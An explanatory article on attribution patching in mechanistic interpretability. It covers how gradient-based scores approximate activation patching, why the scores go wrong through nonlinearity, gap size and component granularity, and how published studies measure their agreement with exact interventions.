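# Why gradient estimates of component ablations go wrong, and how to correct them

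## What does attribution patching estimate, and how?

Attribution patching is a fast way to estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to something the network does. Measuring this directly means replacing the part's output with something else, running the network again and seeing how much the result changes. This takes one run per part, and a large language model can have billions of parts. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation from gradients, the derivatives also used in training. The estimate's error varies from part to part and is sometimes large. Most users of the method work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned.

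### The model and the running example

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard test model, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

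Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and a function called softmax turns those products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

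The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a curved function that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Layer normalization rescales the input that each attention or MLP layer reads from the stream, so that its entries have a standard deviation of one. After the last layer, a final normalization and a matrix turn the stream at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

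A component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, a single query, key or value vector, a neuron, or a whole layer's output. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given prompt.

The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. This logit difference is the metric, M, the single number read from the model's output. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a small subnetwork, of 26 heads. These include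 "name movers", which attend from the final position to the right name and copy it to the output. The task is still used as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is one token and the template varies in controlled ways.

Using the logit difference as the metric removes some effects that don't bear on which name the model chooses. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the method under that name, that parts of the model that only detect that a name is due should raise both logits about equally, so their effects cancel. GPT-2 Small's built-in preference of about one logit for "John" does not cancel, so Nanda also runs each prompt pair with the roles swapped and averages the results.

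### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation to remove the information it carried. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, and suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on a component's average output as a constant. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. Their reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the natural answer.

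Activation patching takes the replacement from a specific counterfactual prompt, chosen to contrast with the clean prompt on which the behaviour is studied. Nanda pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", whose answer is "John". Only one word differs. A component that detects English, or that registers an upcoming name, has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing. The experiment therefore isolates the components that depend on which name is repeated, but it cannot measure the effect of anything the two prompts share.

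Write a for the component's activation in the run that is being altered, and δ for the activation gap, the replacement minus the original. Activation patching measures the exact effect

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

with all later layers recomputed after the replacement.

Activation patching can run in two directions. Noising puts counterfactual activations into the clean run to see what breaks, and denoising puts clean activations into the counterfactual run to see what restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. If a later component works only when A and B both carry their clean values (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still wrong. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both, while noising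 them one at a time finds neither. Redundant heads behave like an OR gate. They occur in the indirect-object circuit, where "backup" name movers take over when the regular ones are ablated.

| Intervention | Prompt the model runs on | Replacement | Activation gap δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | clean | zero | −a |
| Mean ablation | clean | average over a reference set | average − a |
| Noising | clean | activation from the counterfactual run | counterfactual − clean |
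| Denoising | counterfactual | activation from the clean run | clean − counterfactual |

Nanda illustrates denoising by patching the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the repeated name restores the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching works changes to the final one, so these are the layers where the model moves the information about which name was repeated. This coarse experiment takes a few hundred runs at most, but making the same map for every head at every position, or for every neuron, takes many more.

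### The first-order score

Hold the prompt fixed and treat the metric as a function of one component's activation, with the later layers free to respond. Any smooth function has a Taylor expansion around the point where it currently sits:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here g is the gradient of M at a, meaning the list of slopes of M with respect to each entry of the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Move M(a) to the left-hand side and the left becomes the exact effect Δ. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and throws the rest away:

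Δ ≈ g·δ.

The product g·δ is the first-order score, and a, where the gradient is taken, is the linearization point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the method in the same terms. The score would be exact if M were linear along the path from a to a + δ, so every failure of the method comes from nonlinearity in M along that path.

Both factors take little compute. One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the counterfactual prompt give every component's activation on both, and subtracting gives every δ. A single backward pass gives the gradients. Backpropagation starts from the metric and works back through the model by the chain rule, computing the derivative of the metric with respect to each activation along the way. Training uses these derivatives only to update the weights, but attribution patching stores them. Two forward passes and one backward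 pass are therefore enough to score every component, with only multiplication and addition left to do.

The backward pass runs on the clean prompt for noising and on the counterfactual prompt for denoising. Nanda uses denoising. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) mostly use noising in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of where the estimate fails.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanics. Say a head's output has three entries: (2.0, 1.0, −0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) on the counterfactual one. For noising, the gap is δ = (−1.5, 0, 1.0). Let the gradient on the clean run be g = (1.2, −0.8, 0.2). Then

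g·δ = (1.2 × −1.5) + (−0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1.0) = −1.6.

By this estimate, patching this head would cut the logit difference by 1.6. The second entry contributes nothing, even though the metric is quite sensitive to it, because its value is the same on both prompts. A component can score highly only if its activation differs between the prompts in entries where the metric's gradient is nonzero.

A toy model shows how the estimate can go wrong. It has three scalar components, u, v and w, and the metric M = 2u + v²/2 − w²/2. The clean values are u = 1.5, v = 2 and w = 0, so M = 5. The counterfactual values are u = 0.5, v = 1 and w = 2.

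| Component | Gap δ | Gradient g | First-order score g·δ | Exact effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| v | −1 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The metric is linear in u, so the score for u is correct. The metric is curved in v, and the score overestimates v's effect by a third. For w, the linearization point is at a local maximum, where the slope is zero, so the score is zero even though w matters as much as u. All three cases occur in real models, and how often the third occurs is an empirical question.

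The metric itself can cause the third case. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a natural measure of how much a patch changes the model's output. But it is zero when nothing has been patched and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component scores zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore avoid KL divergence and use task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

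Because the estimate is linear, a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. One can therefore compute the most fine-grained scores first and add them up afterwards. The sums hold only within a layer, because the activations of later heads already depend on those of earlier ones. When researchers average over many prompt pairs, they usually take the absolute value of each pair's score first. Otherwise, a component that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others could have an average score near zero.

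### What the shortcut saves

In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per position. Kramár and colleagues give this figure to show why exhaustive activation patching is impractical. Even at a thousand forward passes a second, which would be very fast for a model of that size, patching every activation separately would take a month for one pair of prompts, while attribution patching needs only three passes.

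For a smaller case, Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching them individually at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a bit unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head across all positions together, then patch separate positions only for the heads that mattered. That helps a great deal with heads, but less with billions of neurons.

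### Scoring connections

A component's score doesn't show which later components its influence passes through. To find out, researchers look at edges, the connections between an earlier component and a later one. The exact intervention on an edge changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. It keeps everything in between at its original value, then runs the rest of the model from the later component onward. GPT-2 Small has 28,512 such edges between its attention heads alone, since each head can feed the query, key or value of every head in every later layer.

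The gradient version is known as edge attribution patching. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a later component is the sum of what all earlier ones wrote, and a small change has the same effect on that input whichever of them it came from. So the gradient for every edge entering a component is just the gradient at that component's input, as Syed and colleagues show, and the ordinary backward pass already supplies it. In the noising direction, the edge's score is

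Attribution patching estimates the change in M as (earlier component's output on the counterfactual prompt − its output on the clean prompt) · (gradient of M with respect to the later component's input).

The first factor involves only the earlier component and the second only the later one, so we can compute each factor once per component and then multiply all the pairs. The number of model runs stays at three, but the number of products grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open model, the products take more compute than the factors themselves, even if each MLP layer counts as a single component.

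### From pruning to interpretability

The formula comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, and was used there before it was applied to language models. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) removed feature maps (a layer's output channels) from image classifiers. Their reference was an "oracle" that removed each map in turn and recorded the change in the loss. They judged that this took too much computation to repeat at every step of pruning, so they instead used the size of the gradient times the activation, |g·a|. This is the absolute value of the first-order estimate g·δ for zero ablation, where δ = −a.

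Molchanov and colleagues had to explain why the first-order term should be informative. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, had discarded it and kept the second-order term, on the grounds that training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the first-order term averages out to about zero over many examples but is not zero on each one, so its absolute value still carries information. This problem mostly disappears in interpretability, but only because training has not minimized the logit difference on a chosen prompt.

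In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the idea to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, one to keep the head and zero to remove it, and scored heads by the average absolute derivative of the loss with respect to the mask. By the chain rule, the absolute derivative is again |g·a|, and they note that their score is equivalent to Molchanov's criterion. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could drop about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in the language model BERT with no noticeable drop in performance. Ordering heads by this score worked better than ordering them by the exact effect of removing each one alone, which is possible because the effect of removing one head need not predict the effect of removing fifty. Gradient-based head scores remain in use for pruning, and *Greedy-Gnorm*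 (2026) recomputes its scores after each removal because the old ones become outdated.

Nanda's project at Anthropic in February and March 2022 changed what the component is replaced with. Researchers had already applied activation patching to language models in studies of gender bias and factual recall, and Nanda replaced −a in the pruning formula with the activation gap from patching. The score then ranked components by their contribution to one specific difference between two prompts instead of by their general usefulness. According to Zhang and Wang, the method has since become a routine step in automated circuit discovery. Corrections to it are still appearing, including *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

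### Missed components and false alarms

Nanda proposed using the score to generate hypotheses, then testing the best candidates with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They sort the components by the absolute value of the score, then run activation patching on each in turn, a step they call verification. This makes underestimating a component's effect much more serious than overestimating it, because verification corrects an overestimate but may never reach a component whose score is too low.

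A false positive is a component with a high score and a negligible exact effect, and verification exposes it with one forward pass. A false negative, which has a large exact effect and a small score, is harder to find because it sits among components that nobody is going to check. If the component with the fifth-largest effect is ranked two millionth, a researcher who verifies components in order needs two million forward passes to reach it and has no hint that it is there. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a method by the total number of passes, including those used for estimation, that it takes to find and verify the K components with the largest exact effects. A few overestimates add little to this total, but too many push components with large effects so far down the ranking that the researcher never checks them, which makes them false negatives in practice.

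The asymmetry depends on verification. Basic edge attribution patching keeps the top k edges as the circuit without verifying them, so an overestimated edge goes in unchecked and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

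## How closely do the scores match real interventions?

Checking the scores means running activation patching on the same components, which is the work people use attribution patching to avoid. Published comparisons therefore use small models, coarse components or few prompts. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to none. They depend on which components the researchers patched, which task they used and how they measured agreement, because the same scores can look excellent by one measure and useless by another.

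### Heads, layers and neurons

Nanda made the first comparison, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, by denoising. Scatter plots of score against exact effect showed good agreement for head outputs and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns. Splitting each head by position made little difference. Agreement was also good for whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. It was poor for the residual stream, although a map of those scores still showed roughly where information moves. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embedding. Swapping one token's embedding for another's is a jump between discrete values, which a linear approximation estimates poorly. The write-up gives no correlation coefficients, so these are judgements by eye.

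Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) quantified the same comparison in *RelP*. They took 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in which the two names trade roles, patched by noising, and computed the Pearson correlation between scores and exact effects in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. The modified backward pass that the paper proposes reached 0.956 on the same outputs with the same number of passes, so the exact effects were not inherently hard to predict. One badly misjudged layer can ruin a Pearson correlation, so 0.006 does not mean that every layer's score was wrong. Nanda's plots had such a layer.

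Zhang and Wang report median relative errors, mostly on prompts that ask for a fact, with one token replaced at random. (Their introduction describes denoising, but their notation table describes noising.) For attention heads, the median error was 4.1% in Pythia-410M, 5.1% in GPT-2 Small, 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. For the residual stream, it was 42% in GPT-2 Small and 45% in Pythia-410M, and for whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 46%. These results match the scatter plots except for the MLP layers, where Nanda found the estimates mostly accurate.

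Their neuron figures show that the score's accuracy depends heavily on whether researchers patch a neuron before or after its nonlinear activation function. The exact effect is the same either way, because the same input to the function gives the same output. But the score differs, because patching before the function means using a linear approximation for the function as well as for the rest of the network. The median error fell from 35.2% before the function to 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B.

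Agreement was closest for features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into thousands of more interpretable parts. Zhang and Wang found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 at two layers of GPT-2 Small, using about 2,500 features per layer and 50 indirect-object prompts.

### The largest effects have the largest errors

A median over all heads mostly describes heads that do very little. Zhang and Wang's main measure, the top-5 relative error, is stricter. For each model and task, it averages the absolute error of the scores for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divides by the range of the exact effects. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. The three tasks are the indirect-object task, factual completion, and "greater-than", where a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue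 with a number above 32.

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The errors range from 7% to 69%. I would not rely on the 7% figure, which comes from the greater-than task on Gemma. Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers used in that task, so Zhang and Wang left most of the correction methods out of the comparison. Without that task, the range starts at about 15%.

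Model size explains little of the variation. Across all the model sizes tested, every error is above 40% on the factual task and below 23% on the indirect-object task. This gap could arise because factual recall is harder to linearize or because the tasks use different counterfactual prompts, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The indirect-object prompts swap names, while the factual prompts put a random word from the vocabulary into the sentence.

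The scores are accurate for most heads, which hardly matter, but much less accurate for the few that do matter. For Pythia-410M on 55 factual prompts, the median error over all heads was 4.1% and the top-5 error was 68.7%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on 35 factual prompts, the two figures were 5.4% and 41.6%. The formulas differ, and extreme cases affect a mean more than a median, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully.

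*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* shows the same concentration in the errors. In an illustration on GPT-2, with patching by noising, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. If a component's score was too high or too low on one set of prompts, it was usually off in the same direction on another. Because the errors aren't random noise, averaging over more prompts won't remove them.

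The choice of metric seems to matter less. Zhang and Wang patched 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M before their activation function, and found an error of 33% with the raw logit as the metric, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the log-probability.

### Edges

The one direct comparison for edges is less encouraging. Syed and colleagues used a small model that completes Python docstrings, because measuring every edge exactly in GPT-2 Small took too much computation. They patched by noising, plotted each edge's exact effect against its score, and found an R² of 0.27, which means that a straight line through the scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in exact effects. They call this correlation "fairly weak" and find it surprising, given how well the same scores recovered known circuits.

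The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. I don't think the slope supports this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads:

slope = r × (spread of exact effects ÷ spread of scores).

An R² of 0.27 means that r is about 0.52, so the ratio of spreads is the slope divided by r, 0.531 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.02. Because the scores and the exact effects are about equally spread out, a correlation near one half produces a slope near one half. This slope would appear even if the scores were too low as often as too high.

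The individual outliers give better evidence of overestimation. For the edge with the highest score, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual value and recorded the metric along the way. Corrupting this edge raised the logit difference slightly, although corruption should normally lower it. The curve was concave, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Attribution patching extrapolates linearly from the slope at the clean end, so it predicted a much larger rise than occurred. The curves for the other outlying edges had the same shape.

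### Two robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on recorded demonstrations of household-style tasks. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", or deleting the text. They then denoised the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the error in the predicted movement.

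For GR00T N1.7, the scores and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, and neither differed significantly from zero. The p-values imply about sixty data points for π0.5, which is enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

Prompts that changed a direction explain only part of the mismatch between the scores and the exact effects. In four layers of π0.5, the scores for these prompts were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and at least 0.05 in size. The scores had the wrong sign and were at least about forty times too small. Dropping these prompts raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant, and left the Pearson correlation at 0.097. The two models feed language into the movement generator differently, but they also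 differ in many other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi don't claim to know why the scores match the exact effects so much better in one model than in the other.

### How much checking the ranking saves

A user of the method needs to know how many exact measurements it takes to find the components that matter, which none of these figures directly shows. Kramár and colleagues built their study around this question, using Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they treated the query, key, value and output of every attention head, at every token position, as separate components. In the other, they did the same with every MLP neuron, taken after its activation function, a choice they note favours the score. They patched by noising and used the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token as the metric. They avoided the logit difference partly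 because it is linear in the final logits and so might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is.

Their measure, the total number of passes it takes to find and verify the top K components, is called the cost of verified recall. The worst-ranked of the K determines it:

C(K) = passes used for estimation + score rank of the lowest-ranked of the K components.

C(K) would equal K if the ranking were perfect and estimation took no compute. Suppose the five components with the largest effects, in order, have score ranks 1, 3, 2, 40 and 6. Not counting the passes used for estimation, C(K) for K = 1 to 5 is 1, 3, 3, 40 and 40. The fourth component is a false negative, and it raises C(K) to at least 40 for every K from 4 up. Finding any four of the top five takes only 6 passes, which is why Kramár and colleagues also report the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top components.

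The relative cost reduces the whole curve to one number so that methods can be compared across many settings. It is a weighted geometric mean of C(K)/K, with weight 1/K, so the top ten components count about as much as the next ninety. In the invented case it is 1.7, which seems respectable but doesn't show that finding the fourth component took ten times as many passes as it should have.

In one comparison, attribution patching outperformed every method that tried to use exact interventions more efficiently. One of these methods patches random subsets of components and compares the runs that include a given component with those that don't. Another patches fixed blocks of components, then searches within the blocks that have large effects. Attribution patching still ranked many queries and keys with large exact effects far down the list in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for the country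 of Barcelona, with Beijing as the counterfactual city. It had fewer bad misses among neurons.

These prompt pairs differ in one or two words, so they may be unusually easy cases. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a pair of unrelated snippets of web text, one about a festival and one about rules and regulations. Attribution patching was "only somewhat less effective" on this pair. They call this tentative evidence that the method doesn't need a carefully matched counterfactual. That caution seems right, because they tested only one such pair and picked it so that the smallest model predicted both snippets well. Attribution patching also performed well when they averaged over 120 indirect-object pairs, and over a set of prompts where the model must choose between "a" and "an".

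*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports how many of the top-scoring neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B one must verify before the total remaining error falls to 1% of the total effect. It took 32 neurons for a subject–verb agreement task, 2,416 for the indirect-object task, and 5,664 for factual completion, which is about two fifths of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Factual completion was also the worst task for attention heads, and this time the metric was a logit difference.

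| Study | Models | Components | Task and direction | Agreement of the uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | GPT-2 Small | heads, layers, residual stream | indirect object; denoising | good by eye, except for the residual stream and first MLP layer |
| Syed and colleagues | small docstring model | edges | docstrings; noising | R² = 0.27 |
| Kramár and colleagues | Pythia, 410M to 12B | head parts, neurons | three prompt pairs, two larger sets; noising | cheaper than the subset and block searches; bad misses among queries and keys |
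| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | eight, 70M to 7B | layer outputs, residual stream | indirect object, 100 pairs; noising | r = 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large |
| Zhang and Wang | six, 124M to 9B | attention heads | three tasks, 35 to 280 prompts; direction unclear | top-5 error 7% to 69%; Kendall's τ 0.35 to 0.72 |
| *Correcting Attribution Patching* | Gemma-2-9B | neurons | three tasks; noising | 32 to 5,664 checks per layer to reach 1% error |
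| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | attention output of selected layers | robot instructions; denoising | r = 0.089 and r = 0.946 |

### Why the measures disagree

In a hypothetical model with 1,000 components, five have exact effects of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the rest have no effect. The table below shows the results of applying four measures to three faulty sets of scores for this model.

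| Fault in the scores | Pearson correlation | Top-5 relative error | Top-5 recall | Passes to verify all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is half the exact effect | 1.00 | 30% | 100% | 5 |
| The component with effect 4 scores 0 | 0.96 | 8% | 80% | about 500 |
| One component with no effect scores 30 | 0.44 | 0% | 80% | 6 |

Halving every score gives the largest top-5 error but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the ranking. The false negative barely lowers the correlation, because the other 999 scores are right, but to find it the researcher must search through the hundreds of components tied at zero. The false alarm more than halves the correlation but wastes only one pass. A ranking can therefore work well in practice even when R² is 0.27, and there can still be a serious miss when the correlation is 0.95.

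Rank correlations have a different weakness, in that they barely reflect the order of the most important components. Kendall's τ is the share of component pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Zhang and Wang report it for seven of their fourteen combinations of model and task, with values from 0.35 (Pythia-410M, indirect object) to 0.72 (Gemma-2-2B, factual completion). Ignoring ties, these values mean that the score orders a random pair of heads correctly about 68% and 86% of the time. But GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, of which only 45 are within the top ten, so nearly all of τ comes from comparisons that involve a head too unimportant to include in a circuit.

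Scores can rank components more accurately yet have larger errors in magnitude. Of the seven combinations, the two with the highest τ also have the two largest top-5 errors. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the scores of the top five heads are off by 18%, but their ranking still gets a perfect 1.000 on NDCG, a search-engine measure that rewards putting the right items near the top.

Top-k recall is the share of the k components with the largest exact effects that are also among the k highest scores. It seems the most practical of these measures, but it ignores how far down the ranking the missed components fall. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 of layer 4 has an exact effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, which ranks it 7th, but its score of 0.174 ranks it 27th. Top-10 recall counts this as one miss, the same as if the score had ranked the head 11th or last.

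Recall also depends on whether one averages before or after ranking the heads. For factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang average each head's absolute scores over 55 prompts before ranking, and get a τ of 0.72, the best in their set. In their comparison with GIM, a rival gradient method, the score recovers only 47% of the top five heads. This must be an average of several comparisons, presumably one per prompt, because a single top five can only yield a multiple of 20%. It is far better than the 2% expected from guessing, but it means that a ranking can be good for a task as a whole and still be unreliable on any one prompt.

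### Why there is no single false-negative rate

How often attribution patching misses an important component depends on how large an effect must be to count as important and how small a score must be to count as a miss. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, it misses 30% of the top five heads and 50% of the top ten. On the indirect-object task in the same model, it misses 12% of the top five and 7% of the top ten. On factual completion in Pythia-410M, it misses 69% of the top five.

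Those figures are all for attention heads and come from a single paper. They would also change with a different choice of replacement activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% when the counterfactual prompt had one random token, 16.1% when the activations came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when they were set to zero. In Pythia-1B, the random token gave the largest error, 42.6%, though that figure comes from a small sample with unusually large activation gaps. The error there was 12.8% with a different prompt and 13.8% with zero.

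To count false negatives, researchers need to measure exact effects for components with low scores, which are the ones it normally makes sense to skip. Wulff and Cangelosi, for example, ran activation patching on layers they had selected using attribution patching. This is the right way to confirm a finding, and it exposed serious errors in π0.5, but a layer that wrongly scored near zero for every kind of instruction might have been left out of the comparison.

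## How do the size of the change and the point where the gradient is taken affect the error?

In Pythia-410M, the median error is 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream. The terms of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching drops help to explain the difference. Subtracting the first-order score from the exact effect leaves the error:

E = Δ − g·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is again the Hessian at the linearization point. The product δᵀHδ multiplies each second derivative by the two matching entries of the gap and sums the results, which gives the curvature of the metric in the direction the patch moves the activation. When the activation is a single number, the product is M″δ². If the product is positive, the slope increases along the gap and the exact effect is above the score, and if it is negative, the exact effect is below the score.

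Φ collects the terms of third order and higher. Zhang and Wang bound it by

|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the gap and L₃ is a limit on how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance along the path. If the Hessian never changed, the metric would be quadratic and Φ would be zero. After a fraction t of the path, the Hessian can have drifted by at most L₃t‖δ‖. Drift early in the path has longer to act, so it gets a weight of 1 − t, and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6.

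The error depends more on the powers of δ than on the constants. For example, if M = eˣ and the original activation is at x = 0, the slope and the second derivative there are both 1.

| Gap δ | Exact effect | Score | Error | Leading term ½δ² | Error ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.221 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.492 | 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 23% |
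| 0.8 | 1.226 | 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.320 | 53% |

Each time the gap doubles, the leading term of the error quadruples. The whole error grows by slightly more (factors of 4.1, 4.3, then 4.6) because the cubic and higher terms grow faster than the leading term. The score only doubles, so the relative error also roughly doubles.

Zhang and Wang checked the cubic bound on attention heads by probing the Hessian at the start, middle and end of each path. The bound held for 82% of head–prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three probes in one direction can only underestimate L₃, so the exceptions don't refute the bound. The bound doesn't guarantee that Φ is small. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, adding the quadratic term to the score raised the top-5 error from 22% to 47%, so the higher-order terms must be large there.

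### Why small components do better

A whole layer's gap is the sum of its heads' gaps. The first-order score of the layer is therefore the sum of the heads' scores, but the quadratic term doesn't add up in this way. With 12 heads whose gaps are d₁ to d₁₂, it is

½ (d₁ + … + d₁₂)ᵀ H (d₁ + … + d₁₂),

which multiplies out into 12 terms with one head each and 132 terms that pair one head with another. Patching the heads one at a time involves only the first 12. If all 144 terms had the same size and sign, the layer's leading error would be 144 times that of one head while its score was only 12 times as large, so the relative error would be 12 times worse. If the signs vary, much of this cancels. That may be why Nanda's plots showed good agreement for most whole layers, even though the argument suggests they should do worse than heads.

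Whether a change is small depends on the rest of the residual stream, because later layers normalize the stream before using it. Nanda points out that the relevant quantity is therefore the share of the stream that a patch changes. One head in the middle of the network usually contributes a small share, while patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position. An early layer's output is also a large share, because few other layers have added to the stream yet.

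The length of the gap alone predicts the error poorly, especially across models. In Zhang and Wang's check of the bound, the median gap for a head was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 Small, but the median error of the scores was only a little higher in Gemma (7.4% against 5.1%). Gemma's activations are on a larger scale, but its metric curves less per unit of activation (the median estimate of L₃ was about a seventh of GPT-2's), so the two differences largely offset each other.

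The number of nonlinear steps after the component also affects the error, so Nanda expects the method to work best near the end of a model or circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the median estimate of L₃ fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for those in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth, so this pattern may not be general.

Kramár and colleagues also expect coarse components to be less linear, though they tested only fine-grained ones. They suggest that researchers who want to patch whole layers may do better with ordinary activation patching. This is usually feasible. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so patching each across all positions takes 24 forward passes per prompt pair.

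### The counterfactual prompt sets the gap

Researchers set δ indirectly by choosing the counterfactual prompt. In Nanda's pair, the prompts are identical up to the second "John". Each activation in GPT-2 depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so every activation before that word is the same on both prompts, and its δ, score and exact effect are all zero. Swapping the whole sentence for another would make δ nonzero for nearly every activation.

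A less similar prompt widens the gap between the activations and can also change several features that the model combines, a case Nanda distinguishes from changing only one feature. A name mover, for example, combines the identity of the repeated name, which it gets from its query, with the position of each name, which it gets from its keys. Call these features q and k, and suppose the behaviour depends on their product, M = qk. If the counterfactual prompt changes only q, from 0 to 1, while k stays at 1, the metric is linear along the path and the score is right. If one large activation carries both features and both go from 0 to 1, the exact effect is 1, but the score is 0 because both slopes are zero at the start. The missing effect comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of H. Residual-stream patches are the most prone to this error because the stream carries many features at once.

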